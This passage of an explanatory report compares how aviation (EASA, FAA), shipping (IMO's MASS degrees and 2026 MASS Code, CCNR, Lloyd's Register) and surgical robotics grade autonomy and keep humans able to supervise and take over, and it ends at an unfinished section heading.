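The first and last uses have the same AI level, because in both the software only displays information and the pilots do the flying. But the last is by far the most dangerous in the table, and its low AI level would not make it acceptable. The second and third uses both have assurance level C, but for the third the company must also show that pilots can monitor the steering and take over in time.

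EASA uses its levels to help determine what evidence is needed about people, and severity to determine how strict the engineering must be. This combination answers the common objection that autonomy grades are a poor guide to risk, because EASA doesn't use its levels to measure risk. The arrangement is sensible, although severity could determine the engineering requirements without the levels.

Mefby reports one proposed change to the treatment of severity. If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A runway aid that prevented many landing accidents might qualify. The company's estimate of how many accidents the system prevents might be less certain than the dangers of the system's failures, so EASA would need good data from service before granting the reduction.

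### The 2025 proposal and its critics

EASA's concept papers are not binding, but the agency already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

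EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl, it excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and those that continue to learn in service, and comments were due by 10 February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 had closed on 12 August.

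Pilots' organisations object to giving such systems authority. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) said humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could appear to grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. The ECA and the international pilots' federation IFALPA also said in a December 2025 position paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation*, that AI must support pilots and not replace them.

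Taken literally, the ECA's principle would rule out Level 2, where a system can make and carry out decisions, and would be hard to reconcile with Airbus's hard limits, which already override pilots. The ECA's argument about transparency is stronger. Engineers can inspect the rules behind a hard limit, but they may be unable to explain why a neural network rejected a runway. The ECA therefore considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses and wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else. EASA agrees that AI must be at least as safe as conventional systems, but it cannot require the same kind of proof for software without traceable rules.

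Companies are concerned about the cost of compliance. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* says the industry is assessing whether the requirements could slow development or weaken its competitive position. The training and simulator company CAE was more neutral in Halldale's article. It described the proposal as a way to ensure that AI meets safety expectations and did not object to the levels.

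### One pilot in the cruise

EASA's example of a Level 2B system is a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a reduced crew. The agency also commissioned a study of whether airliners could safely fly with one pilot at the controls, either during the cruise while a second pilot rests or for a whole flight. According to the project fact sheet, the contractor was the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the budget was €930,000 for two years of work from August 2022.

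The researchers used surveys, workshops, consultations with manufacturers and flight simulators. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluates the simulator experiments, which examined pilots' workload, situational awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and when something failed. Other parts of the study dealt with incapacitation, fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking).

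Sleep inertia matters because the resting pilot is the backup for the one flying. In an emergency as brief as Air France 447's, a pilot who had to wake up, reach the cockpit and work out what was happening might be too late to help.

AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the study found current cockpit technology could not adequately deal with incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness or the loss of cross-checking between pilots. The final report, which African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* dates to June 2025, concluded that safety equivalent to a normal crew's "can currently not be demonstrated". AFM's headline goes further than this conclusion, which leaves room for better technology or evidence. EASA's *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* presents the findings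 as input to continuing work on the rules.

The study also shows that Level 2 depends on somebody being able to intervene at any time. If a lone pilot fell asleep, a virtual co-pilot would keep its Level 2B label while operating unsupervised, as at Level 3B. EASA requires applicants to describe the users and their roles, and to plan for degraded conditions. For a reduced crew, that description would need to cover what the system does when its only supervisor stops responding.

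### The American alternative

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, is organized around principles instead of levels. One principle is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. This does not fit well with EASA's "human-AI teaming", though the FAA is objecting to the language of teamwork more than to grading.

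The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can test a fixed version before release, but a system that keeps learning may later behave differently than it did in the tests. EASA makes the same distinction and accepts only frozen models. The FAA also wants to work within existing aviation safety requirements and introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower.

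A manufacturer selling the runway aid in both markets would therefore have to answer some of the same questions twice, about its data and the consequences of an error, but only EASA would ask for an AI level. A common technical standard could reduce the duplication. The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have a joint working group on the subject, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target for EUROCAE's standard, ED-324.

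## Ships: the four degrees of autonomy used to review maritime law

In 2017, IMO did not know which of its rules an autonomous ship would break. Some rules clearly require a person on the ship, for example to hear an alarm on the bridge or fight a fire, while others only mention one in passing. According to IMO's *Regulatory scoping exercise for the use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021), national delegations wanted a clear framework so that designers and owners could show their ships complied.

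IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided to review its treaties rule by rule. IMO announced the start of the work in May 2018, along with a preliminary list of degrees of autonomy. The pandemic delayed the review, which the committee finished in May 2021.

### The four degrees

The committee's definition of an autonomous ship covered any ship that can operate without human interaction "to a varying degree", which was too broad to test a rule against. The committee therefore gave the reviewers four more specific cases, which IMO later published with the results in a circular, MSC.1/Circ.1638:

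| Degree | IMO's name for it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One | Ship with automated processes and decision support | Seafarers on board operate and control the ship. Some operations may be automated and at times unsupervised, but the seafarers are ready to take control. |
| Two | Remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board | Control comes from another location. Seafarers on board are available to take over. |
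| Three | Remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board | Control comes from another location, and there are no seafarers on the ship. |
| Four | Fully autonomous ship | The ship's operating system can make decisions and determine actions by itself. |

IMO says the list "does not represent a hierarchical order", so a Degree Three ship is not necessarily more autonomous than a Degree Two ship. They differ in whether seafarers are on board. IMO also says a ship may operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. For example, *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) reports that the Chinese container ship *Zhi Fei* can sail autonomously, under remote control or with people on board.

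### Two questions in one list

The degrees combine the question of where the crew is with the question of who decides what the ship does. The legal scholar Henrik Ringbom distinguished the two in *Regulating autonomous ships* (2019) and pointed out that each is a sliding scale. Even a simple grid shows what the list leaves out:

| | Crew on board | No crew on board |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | Degree One (from the ship) and Degree Two (from elsewhere) | Degree Three |
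| **Software decides** | No degree | Degree Four |

The empty cell is for a ship that navigates itself with a crew on board, who might be looking after the engines or asleep. One reviewer might call this Degree One, which allows some unsupervised operation if seafarers are ready to take control. Another might choose Degree Four, since its definition does not mention the crew. Degree Four is in the right-hand column because several reviewers assumed that nobody was on board. The choice can affect whether new rules are needed. For the rules on life-saving equipment in SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, the exercise's conclusion was that Degree One needed no action and Degree Four needed a new instrument.

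The small cargo ship that shuttles across a bay with software steering, an engineer on board and a supervisor ashore is also hard to classify. It doesn't fit Degree Two, because the software has control and the engineer may be unable to take over the steering, or Degree Three, because the engineer is on board. Degree Four describes the software correctly, but a reviewer who took it to mean an empty ship would overlook the engineer.

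The choice of four degrees is defensible because it kept the review manageable. Countries volunteered to do the reviewing, and a fifth degree would have meant considering every rule once more. The degrees also only had to differ enough to expose the rules that would cause trouble, so they did not have to describe every real ship.

### Sorting the rules

In the first step, reviewers put each rule into one of four classes for each degree:

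- **A:** the rule applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- **B:** it applies but does not prevent them from operating, and IMO need do nothing.
- **C:** it applies and does not prevent them from operating, but it may have gaps or need amending or clarifying.
- **D:** it does not apply.

In the second step, reviewers chose the best way to deal with the problems. They could interpret the existing text or use an equivalent arrangement that the treaty already allows (option I), amend the text (option II), write a new instrument (option III), or combine these options. They could also choose none of them (option IV).

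The rule on keeping a lookout shows why the answers vary by degree of autonomy. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, still in force in *COLREG* (2026), requires every vessel to maintain "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times and to use any other appropriate means. IMO published its choices for the collision regulations as a whole, so the middle columns below only illustrate how those choices might apply to Rule 5.

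| Degree | How the ship might keep a lookout | Legal question | IMO's choice for the regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | An officer on the bridge looks and listens, with help from radar | May software keep the lookout while the officer is busy elsewhere? | I |
| Two | An operator ashore uses cameras and microphones, and seafarers on board can help | Does watching through a camera count as "sight"? | I or II |
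| Three | The operator ashore relies entirely on the ship's sensors | Is that enough when nobody on board can look or listen? | I or II |
| Four | Software interprets what the sensors detect | Can a machine see and hear in the sense the rule intends? | II |

Hannaford and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether Rule 5 required people on board or allowed sensors to replace a human lookout. Hannaford and colleagues drafted an amendment that would allow "physical or non-physical" sight and hearing, and included it in a survey about ships at Degrees Three and Four. They surveyed 223 licensed deck officers, recruited partly through personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the profession.

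Survey respondents generally supported minor changes to terms and definitions but not adding numbers to the rules. One proposal would have defined a risk of collision by a closest approach of half a nautical mile and a time of six minutes. Such numbers would make the software easier to write, because the regulations require "early and substantial action" and leave the navigator to judge what that means. This wording is a problem whenever software makes decisions, even with a full crew on board. The requirement for "sight and hearing" is a separate problem that arises once the lookout moves ashore, even if a person still makes every decision.

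The exercise also missed a more obvious obstacle in STCW, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, which requires the officer in charge of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a room directly connected with it. At its final meeting, the working group noted that the reviewers had not analysed the treaty's watchkeeping chapter because they had concentrated on training and certification. It left the analysis for later. Ringbom had already concluded in 2019 that IMO's work was failing to address the most important and complex challenges.

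### What reviewers had to assume

The degrees left so much open that reviewers added their own assumptions, and these did not always agree. Degree Four varied the most:

| Subject of the rules | What reviewers assumed |
|---|---|
| Life-saving equipment, navigation and load lines | There is no crew on board at Degree Four. |
| Fire protection, cargo and dangerous goods | A person supervises a Degree Four ship remotely, and people may stay on board during berthing, cargo handling and anchoring. |
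| Navigation | A ship still needs a master as long as it is not fully autonomous. |
| Security and polar waters | Ships cannot carry passengers without seafarers on board. |

A "fully autonomous" ship could therefore have nobody aboard or supervising it in one part of the review, but have a remote supervisor in another. If a fire broke out, the first ship's systems would have to handle it without human help, while a supervisor on shore could decide how the second ship should respond.

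The assumptions may help explain why the degrees made less difference to the results than one might expect. IMO listed 21 treaties, SOLAS chapters and codes as high priorities. For 18 of them, reviewers chose the same options for Degrees Three and Four, and for 13 of those they also chose the same options for Degree Two. If a Degree Four ship has a remote supervisor, it is legally quite similar to a remotely controlled one. The options are also broad, so two ships could both need "amendments" but different ones.

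The STCW reviewers took the treaty to apply to seafarers on board and considered it outside their remit to decide whether a remote operator was a seafarer. For Degree Four they chose option IV, meaning none of the listed remedies. That makes sense for a ship that nobody supervises, but the fire-protection reviewers assumed there would be a remote supervisor. On the STCW reviewers' reading, the treaty would not cover that person's training.

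The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical rules for ships and check whether ships meet them, had noticed the problem before the exercise ended. In its submission to the committee, *Regulatory scoping exercise for the use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021), IACS observed that countries had developed their own assumptions and interpretations. It asked IMO to re-evaluate the degrees and concentrate on functions or tasks. IMO would then write requirements for each function in which software replaced a human or a remote operator replaced someone on board.

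IACS also wanted any definition of autonomy to start from four phases of a task: understanding the situation, analysing the alternatives, deciding and acting. The definition would cover what people and machines each do in every phase. Lee and colleagues divide up surgery in a similar way. With this approach, regulators would not have to decide whether the whole ship was autonomous.

### What the exercise found

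Of the 21 high-priority items, 15 needed no action at Degree One, where the crew is still in control of the ship. All 21 needed some action at Degrees Two and Three.

Many of the difficulties came from a few terms that recur across the treaties. The working group found that IMO had to clarify the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person", especially if people ashore might control the ship. IMO also needed requirements for remote control centres, which were a new concept in its treaties. The group said that one of the most complex issues was a remote operator's qualifications, responsibilities and role as a seafarer.

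The group preferred a single new code because amending each treaty separately could have produced inconsistent answers and confused the rules for conventional ships. It estimated that mandatory rules could not take effect before 1 January 2028. It also wanted IMO to agree early on definitions of "autonomous ship" and "degree of autonomy". In 2021, IMO still expected the code to suit all four degrees, although the results of the exercise included a call to re-evaluate them. The code that IMO adopted in 2026 certifies functions and modes of operation instead of degrees.

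IMO defined the degrees only for its review of maritime law, but other organisations went on using them to describe ships. The marine insurer West P&I still introduced the subject through the four degrees in its guide *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* while the new code was pending. ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary for autonomous ships, is more careful and advises against using "autonomy" without specifying the process, period or conditions. It also distinguishes between kinds of human control, such as steering the ship directly or changing the minimum distance from other ships and letting the software work out the manoeuvre. An operator can switch between these during a voyage.

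### Lloyd's Register and the Rhine

Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, introduced its scale before the IMO began its review. Maritime London's *LR defines ‘autonomy levels’ for ship design and operation* (2016) describes six levels, from AL 1 to AL 6. At AL 6, a fully autonomous ship needs no access during a mission. This is demanding for the machinery as well as the navigation software, because nobody can come aboard to repair a pump.

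The scale was meant to help owners, shipbuilders and equipment makers specify the autonomy they wanted, much as a city does when it orders a GoA4 metro. Splash247's *Lloyd’s Register launches guidance for autonomous ship design* says the levels would form the basis for classifying autonomous ships. As guidance from a classification society, they did not change what the treaties required. In Offshore Energy's *LR Presents Ship Autonomy Classification Scale*, Luis Benito of Lloyd's Register said the levels addressed "classification, regulatory and market drivers".

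The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR), which regulates shipping on the river, needed common terms for discussing new rules. It adopted its first definition of automation levels in December 2018 and planned to amend it by 2020 if experience from research projects showed a need (CCNR, 2019). The current version, *International definition of levels of automation in inland navigation* (2022), has levels from 0 to 5. The examples below come from the CCNR's *Explanatory note related to the international definition of levels of automation* (2022).

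| Level | What the system does | What the human boatmaster does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | At most warns or intervenes | Navigates full-time | Navigation with radar |
| 1: Steering assistance | Steers in particular conditions | Everything else | A rate-of-turn regulator |
| 2: Partial automation | Steers and controls propulsion in particular conditions | Everything else, including avoiding collisions | Advanced track guidance |
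| 3: Conditional automation | Performs all navigation tasks in particular conditions | Responds to requests for help and to system failures | A system that steers and avoids collisions |
| 4: High automation | Also handles its own failures in those conditions | Need not respond in those conditions | A vessel that sails itself between two canal locks but needs a person to pass through them |
| 5: Full automation | Performs all navigation tasks in all conditions | Need not respond | A vessel that handles the whole waterway, including locks and emergencies |

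CCNR's scale is much closer to the car industry's than to IMO's degrees, because its levels are in order and the system takes over all the navigation tasks from Level 3 up. Like IMO, CCNR recognises that a vessel may change level during a voyage, so it also defines a "maximum level", the highest the vessel can reach. Level 4 combines normal operation without human help with the ability to recover from failures. CCNR considered dividing it in two but had too little experience of such vessels.

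CCNR avoids IMO's main difficulty by treating remote control separately from the level of automation. A person or a machine can steer the ship, either from on board or from shore. If the small cargo ship worked on the Rhine, it would be at Level 3 as long as its operator had to respond to problems, whether the operator was on board or ashore.

The operator's location still matters for safety, because a remotely controlled vessel can lose its link to shore. CCNR suggests three solutions: a skilled person on board, a completely redundant remote control system, or enough automation for the vessel to reach a safe place or drop anchor by itself. A less automated vessel may therefore have to meet additional conditions before anyone can control it remotely.

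CCNR's levels would have been a poor substitute for IMO's degrees in the treaty review, because a reviewer could not tell from "Level 3" whether anyone was on board to keep a lookout. The levels also have little legal force of their own. The explanatory note "does not replace or complement future or existing regulations", and competent authorities may set different conditions for remote control. CCNR has begun a separate analysis of its regulations to decide what to amend.

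## Ships: the 2026 code that certifies functions and modes

A cargo ship approved under IMO's new code carries a certificate that comes with a record of the ship's autonomous and remotely operated functions. For each function, the record lists who or what performs it, who or what supervises it, and where they are. The certificate does not state a degree of autonomy.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, under resolution MSC.595(111). It applies to cargo ships whose flag state (the country of registration) considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for autonomous functions. It does not cover passenger ships or warships.

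### What the code uses in place of degrees

The code keeps the treaty review's broad definition of an autonomous ship but does not list degrees of autonomy. The flag state looks at individual functions, such as navigation, fire protection and mooring. Navigation consists of planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. A ship may automate any of these tasks without the others.

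Each function has one or more modes of operation, defined by whether the function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. The four degrees left out a ship that navigates itself with a crew on board. The code classifies that ship's navigation as autonomous, with persons on board.

The operational envelope and the fallback states, by contrast, apply to the ship as a whole.

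In 2021, the classification societies also wanted a definition based on four phases of a task. IMO partly adopted this idea. The code counts acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting as "control actions", but the main table in the certificate record has no column for them. If software proposes a change of course and an operator ashore approves it, neither "autonomous" nor "remotely operated" makes clear who decided, so the owner would have to explain this in the description of who performs the function.

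### The record for an invented freighter

Imagine a 90-metre freighter that carries grain between two ports with nobody on board. A master, an operator and an engineer work in a remote operations centre. The operator steers the ship in harbour, and software steers it at sea unless traffic is heavy. In the record, which IMO calls Form MASS, the main table would look roughly like this:

| Voyage phase | Function | Mode (nobody on board) | Who or what performs it | Who or what supervises it |
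|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Situational awareness | Autonomous | Software on the ship | Operator ashore |
| Harbour | Steering and avoiding collisions | Remotely operated | Operator ashore | Master ashore |
| Harbour | Mooring | Autonomous | Mooring system on the ship | Operator ashore |
| Harbour | Machinery | Autonomous | Software on the ship | Engineer ashore |
| Sea | Situational awareness | Autonomous | Software on the ship | Operator ashore |
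| Sea | Steering and avoiding collisions, in light traffic | Autonomous | Software on the ship | Operator ashore |
| Sea | Steering and avoiding collisions, in heavy traffic | Remotely operated | Operator ashore | Master ashore |
| Sea | Machinery | Autonomous | Software on the ship | A second program on the ship, which alerts the engineer ashore |

On the old list, the freighter would be closest to Degree Three in harbour and Degree Four at sea. Those labels would not show that software keeps the lookout in both places. They also would not show that in heavy traffic the operator has to steer and the master has to supervise, which leaves the centre with less capacity for anything else.

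The record states the ship's limits too. The freighter might be allowed to operate only in winds of up to 17 metres per second, with no more than 15 other ships within six nautical miles, and where its communication links are good enough. The record also lists the ship's fallback states, contingency plans, survey requirements and approved remote operations centres. A centre needs a certificate of its own for each ship it operates, so an owner running five freighters from one centre would need ten certificates.

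Another part of the code lists authorised deviations from existing rules. STCW, the treaty on training and watchkeeping, requires the officer of the watch to be on the bridge or in a directly connected room, but IMO now suggests that a flag state may count a remote operations centre as meeting this requirement. This interprets "directly connected" loosely, since the centre may be hundreds of kilometres from the ship. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), one delegation objected that there was too little experience with these centres to decide the matter. The code leaves the collision regulations, including the lookout rule, unchanged.

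If the owner of the small cargo ship that shuttles across a bay put an engineer on board to look after the machinery, the ship's mode would change and the master should be on board too, unless the engineer was qualified to be the master. IMO wants the master physically present whenever there are crew or other persons on the ship. The owner might then save less by moving the bridge ashore, and might prefer to have nobody on board.

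### From a degraded state to a contingency plan

Suppose the freighter is at sea and has two independent communication links, one by satellite and one by coastal radio. A series of failures might go like this:

1. **Degraded state.** The satellite link fails. The ship remains inside its operational envelope, because the owner has designed the radio link to carry all the necessary data alone. The operator receives an alert that the ship has lost its backup.
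2. **Fallback state.** The radio link fails too. Nobody ashore can supervise the ship, so it is outside its envelope. It slows down, holds its position and continues to avoid other vessels while it tries to reconnect.
3. **Contingency plan.** The engine stops, and a current carries the ship towards shallow water. The ship drops its anchor automatically, and the owner sends a tug.

The designers have to work out these responses before the ship enters service, including how the ship returns to normal operation. Under the code, anchors should work automatically or by remote control in a fallback state or an emergency. With both links down, the freighter could not signal to its remote operators that it had entered a fallback state, so they would have to infer what it was doing from the loss of contact.

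The same response may not suit every part of a voyage. A freighter that stopped in a narrow harbour channel could block other traffic, so its owner might arrange for it to anchor in a reserved area. IMO allows several fallback states and expects the record to show when each applies. A ship outside its envelope is in an "unsafe state" if a failure has kept it from reaching a fallback state. The ship should raise an alert if it can't enter a fallback state.

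The code uses one of these terms, "fallback state", inconsistently. Its chapter on system design applies the term to a system that continues at reduced performance after a failure. Elsewhere in the code, a ship with such a system is in a degraded state, not a fallback state, as long as it remains inside its envelope. An engineer who followed the design chapter might record a fallback state every time a backup radar took over. IMO should correct this before the code becomes binding.

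Showing that the limits are right will be harder than writing them down. In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the marine engineering institute's group on autonomous ships, asks how a vessel can tell that it is approaching its limits and what evidence would show that its fallback behaviour is safe. For the freighter's wind limit of 17 metres per second, for example, the owner has to specify whether the figure refers to gusts or an average, and the ship has to start for shelter early enough to arrive before the wind gets that strong. Talbot thinks engineers and regulators should work on these questions, and he doesn't consider them an argument against the code.

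### Five steps to approval

IMO sets out five steps for approving a ship. For the freighter, they would involve the following:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The owner writes a "concept of operations", which describes what the ship will do, within what limits, and how people will be involved. The owner also submits early designs, a broad risk assessment and a draft of the requirements the ship will have to meet.
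2. **Preliminary design approval.** The owner assesses the risks of every function affected by autonomous or remote operation. A task allocation summary shows what people and machines do in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the flag state to judge the operators' workload. The owner also lists deviations from existing rules and plans the tests.
3. **Testing.** The owner tests individual systems, runs simulations and then tries out the whole ship. Simulation should not replace full-scale tests. A provisional certificate allows the freighter to operate during the trials, but only for a stated period and in a stated area.
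4. **Final approval.** The owner shows that the test results and final designs meet the agreed requirements. After a survey, the flag state or an organisation it recognises issues the full certificate.
5. **Operation.** If the owner changes the concept of operations, for instance by raising the traffic limit from 15 ships to 25, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

The steps may overlap, and the flag state may accept a different process. A rule like the one in the last step might have caught the change to MCAS on the 737 MAX, but it works only if the owner reports the change and the flag state asks for enough new evidence.

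Aviation authorities set numerical limits on the probability of dangerous failures. IMO instead asks for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" and leaves the owner and flag state to agree on how to judge it, so two flag states could require quite different evidence for the same freighter.

### People who can always take over

Section 8.7 of the code limits how far an owner can remove people from a ship's operation. Every ship should have a human master in every mode. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time. The people managing the ship should understand what its systems report, supervise those systems, and override them if necessary. They should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, with ample time and enough information to do so.

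Other provisions turn this into design requirements. The navigation override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. Software may draw up a voyage plan but should not be able to use or change it until the master has approved it.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that human control seems to contradict the code's definition of "autonomous", which refers to working without human intervention. Friedman, who studies international law at the University of Haifa, doubts that any function could be fully autonomous under these rules, and also cites the requirement for a minimum crew. The final text was not yet public when she wrote in June 2026, so she used the draft that IMO's working group started from.

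The adopted text is logically consistent. It applies "autonomous" to processes or equipment "designed and verified" to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. This describes a capability, whereas section 8.7 concerns supervision and authority. The freighter's software may be able to avoid a collision by itself while an operator remains ready to override it, much as a controller can stop an unattended metro train. In its public announcement, IMO (2026) made this distinction harder to see by applying the definition to the whole ship.

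There would be a contradiction under Newman's definition, by which a supervised task is not autonomous. IMO does not use that definition.

The adopted text also resolves the point about crew by allowing remote operators to fill the required positions and the master to work ashore, so the freighter can sail with nobody on board. Friedman also asks whether software could perform remote operation without a person. The code is unclear on this, because it defines a remote operator as a qualified person but also allows a software agent to be located off the ship. If a program on a shore computer steered the freighter, people could argue over whether the mode was autonomous or remote, but the record would still show what was steering and from where.

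The objection is stronger for voyage planning, which cannot be completely autonomous if the master must approve every plan. It also holds for a ship without human supervision, as some reviewers had imagined at Degree Four. Such a ship would not satisfy section 8.7.

People cannot always be ready to take over a ship without a crew, because nobody ashore can control the freighter after it has lost both links. The fallback state has to protect the ship while both links are down.

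Supervising several ships at once is also difficult. The code sets no maximum number of ships for each operator or master, and leaves the flag state to approve the staffing. Suppose one operator supervises four freighters and a satellite failure affects all of them. If the operator needs two minutes to understand and correct the situation on each ship, the fourth would wait six minutes and travel 1.2 nautical miles at 12 knots. To apply section 8.7 properly, a flag state would need to consider how many ships could need help at once, as well as how many one person can watch when none do.

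### Why the degrees disappeared

IMO's papers show more clearly when its terms changed than why. In a submission published by IMO (2022), Japan and Russia listed revising the degrees of autonomy "as necessary" among the tasks for a new instrument. By June 2023, the Maritime Safety Committee had agreed to use "operational envelope", "concept of operations" and "modes of operation" as working terms, according to a position paper by IACS (2026). IMO's account of the final negotiations does not include a reason for leaving the degrees out. It records that one delegation still spoke of ships with "higher levels of autonomy" when it raised strict liability.

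The most likely explanation is the one the classification societies gave in 2021, that IMO had to write requirements for particular functions, but the degrees of autonomy described whole ships. This fits the code's instruction to apply its provisions to individual functions, even when people on board handle others.

Shipping Australia (2026) correctly describes the code as concerned with how functions work within defined conditions, rather than with placing the whole ship into a degree of autonomy. Some trade coverage still describes the code by degrees. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, reports that it "covers four degrees of autonomy" and addresses all of them, but the code contains no rules specific to Degree Three ships.

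People may keep using the degrees in conversation because they are short. The freighter's table has eight rows for only four functions, so a port official could not use it to compare two ships at a glance. Comparison will be even harder if owners divide the functions differently. IMarEST warns of fragmentation if every operator, supplier, classification society and regulator develops its own taxonomy, and proposes a common interpretation that does not depend on any one supplier's technology. A standard list of functions to use in the record would be a good first step.

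### The route to binding rules

IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through the safety treaty SOLAS. Before that, an "experience-building phase" is meant to show how well the voluntary version works.

According to IMO's report of the May session, several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious but kept its 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit. It had no time to draft a framework for the experience-building phase. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea wanted standardised data and strict deadlines. Other participants worried that reporting would be burdensome or that developing countries lacked the expertise for it.

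For training standards, the committee agreed to start with the general provisions in the voluntary code, write guidance during the experience-building phase, and make the standards mandatory later.

The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so there was no outcome to report in early December. Its working group is due to draft the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store. The template matters because IMO can learn little about section 8.7 unless owners report how often people had to take over and whether they did so in time.

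## Do different assessors give the same system the same grade?

A regulator or buyer can attach a rule to an autonomy grade only if two competent people who examine the same machine give it the same grade. In surgery, Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot TSolution One at Level 3, while Gumbs and colleagues put active bone milling at Level 4. If the FDA ever treated Levels 4 and 5 as high-risk, as some have speculated, TSolution One would need the agency's most demanding approval under the second grading but not the first.

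### Conflicting grades for robots that cut bone

Other assessors disagree even more widely. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) uses the scale of Yang and colleagues to grade TSolution One, formerly called ROBODOC, at three points in its history. It puts the robot at Level 0 for its first hip operations in 1992, at Level 2 for knee operations in 2000, and at Level 3 under its new name in 2012. The Level 0 grade is hard to defend, because a Level 0 robot only follows the user's commands and ROBODOC milled the bone by itself.

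Dentists use similar robots to prepare the jaw for implants. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba-Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts the ones that drill by themselves at Level 2, also on Yang and colleagues' scale. The review *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* calls ROBODOC "fully autonomous", although the surgeon has to press an emergency stop button if something unexpected happens.

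| Assessor | Machine | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | All cleared surgical robots | No autonomy |
| Rivero-Moreno and colleagues | ROBODOC / TSolution One | Level 0, 2 or 3, depending on the year |
| Jorba-Garcia and colleagues | Dental robots that drill by themselves | Level 2 |
| Lee and colleagues | TSolution One | Level 3 |
| Gumbs and colleagues | Active bone-milling robots | Level 4 |
| *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* | ROBODOC | "Fully autonomous" |

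Some of the spread is legitimate, because these assessors did not all use the same scale and the machines changed over the years. But Rivero-Moreno and colleagues also put da Vinci at Level 0 in 2000 and at Level 2 in 2005, when surgeons first used it to remove tumours from the base of the tongue. The surgeon controlled every movement in both cases. They gave a radiosurgery robot a grade of "Level 2-3", which does not settle whether a rule with a threshold at Level 3 would apply to it.

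### Which words produce the difference

Gumbs and colleagues describe Levels 2 to 4 as increasing degrees of autonomous action under a surgeon's supervision, but do not say what separates one level from the next. They put bone milling at Level 4 because the robot removes the bone "as a programmed sequence" once the surgeon has validated a plan and shown the robot where the bone is.

Lee and colleagues use almost the same word for a much lower grade. Their Level 2 robots carry out "preprogrammed, automated actions" using information that the surgeon provides. Laser eye surgery, which Gumbs and colleagues also put at Level 4, would probably be at Level 2 under Lee and colleagues' definitions, because the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye before the lasers start.

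TSolution One would not reach Level 4 on Lee and colleagues' scale either. A Level 4 robot has to choose the best plan itself and be able to finish even if the surgeon never intervenes. According to Rivero-Moreno and colleagues, TSolution One can't tell tissue types apart, so the surgeon has to keep soft tissue out of the cutter's way.

Whether it belongs at Level 3 or Level 2 depends on what counts as the "plan". Lee and colleagues grade it as though the cutting path were the plan. But the FDA filing, as Innolitics reproduces it, says only that the workstation "aids a surgeon in planning" where the implant will go. An assessor could also reasonably regard the implant's position as the plan, conclude that the surgeon made it, and choose Level 2.

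The two teams also grade different things. Lee and colleagues grade a whole robot by its most autonomous capability, while Gumbs and colleagues call the milling "a level-4 action on tissue". They may well agree about what the robot does and disagree only about whether planning should count toward the grade.

Another distinction could lower the grade further. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* calls an action "automatic" if the machine interprets no data before performing it, and "autonomous" if it does. One of its examples is a surgical stapler that measures the tissue and does not fire if the tissue is too thick. By this test, the stapler is more clearly autonomous than a robot that makes scheduled cuts regardless of what is in front of it.

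### How Level 3 changed in the retelling

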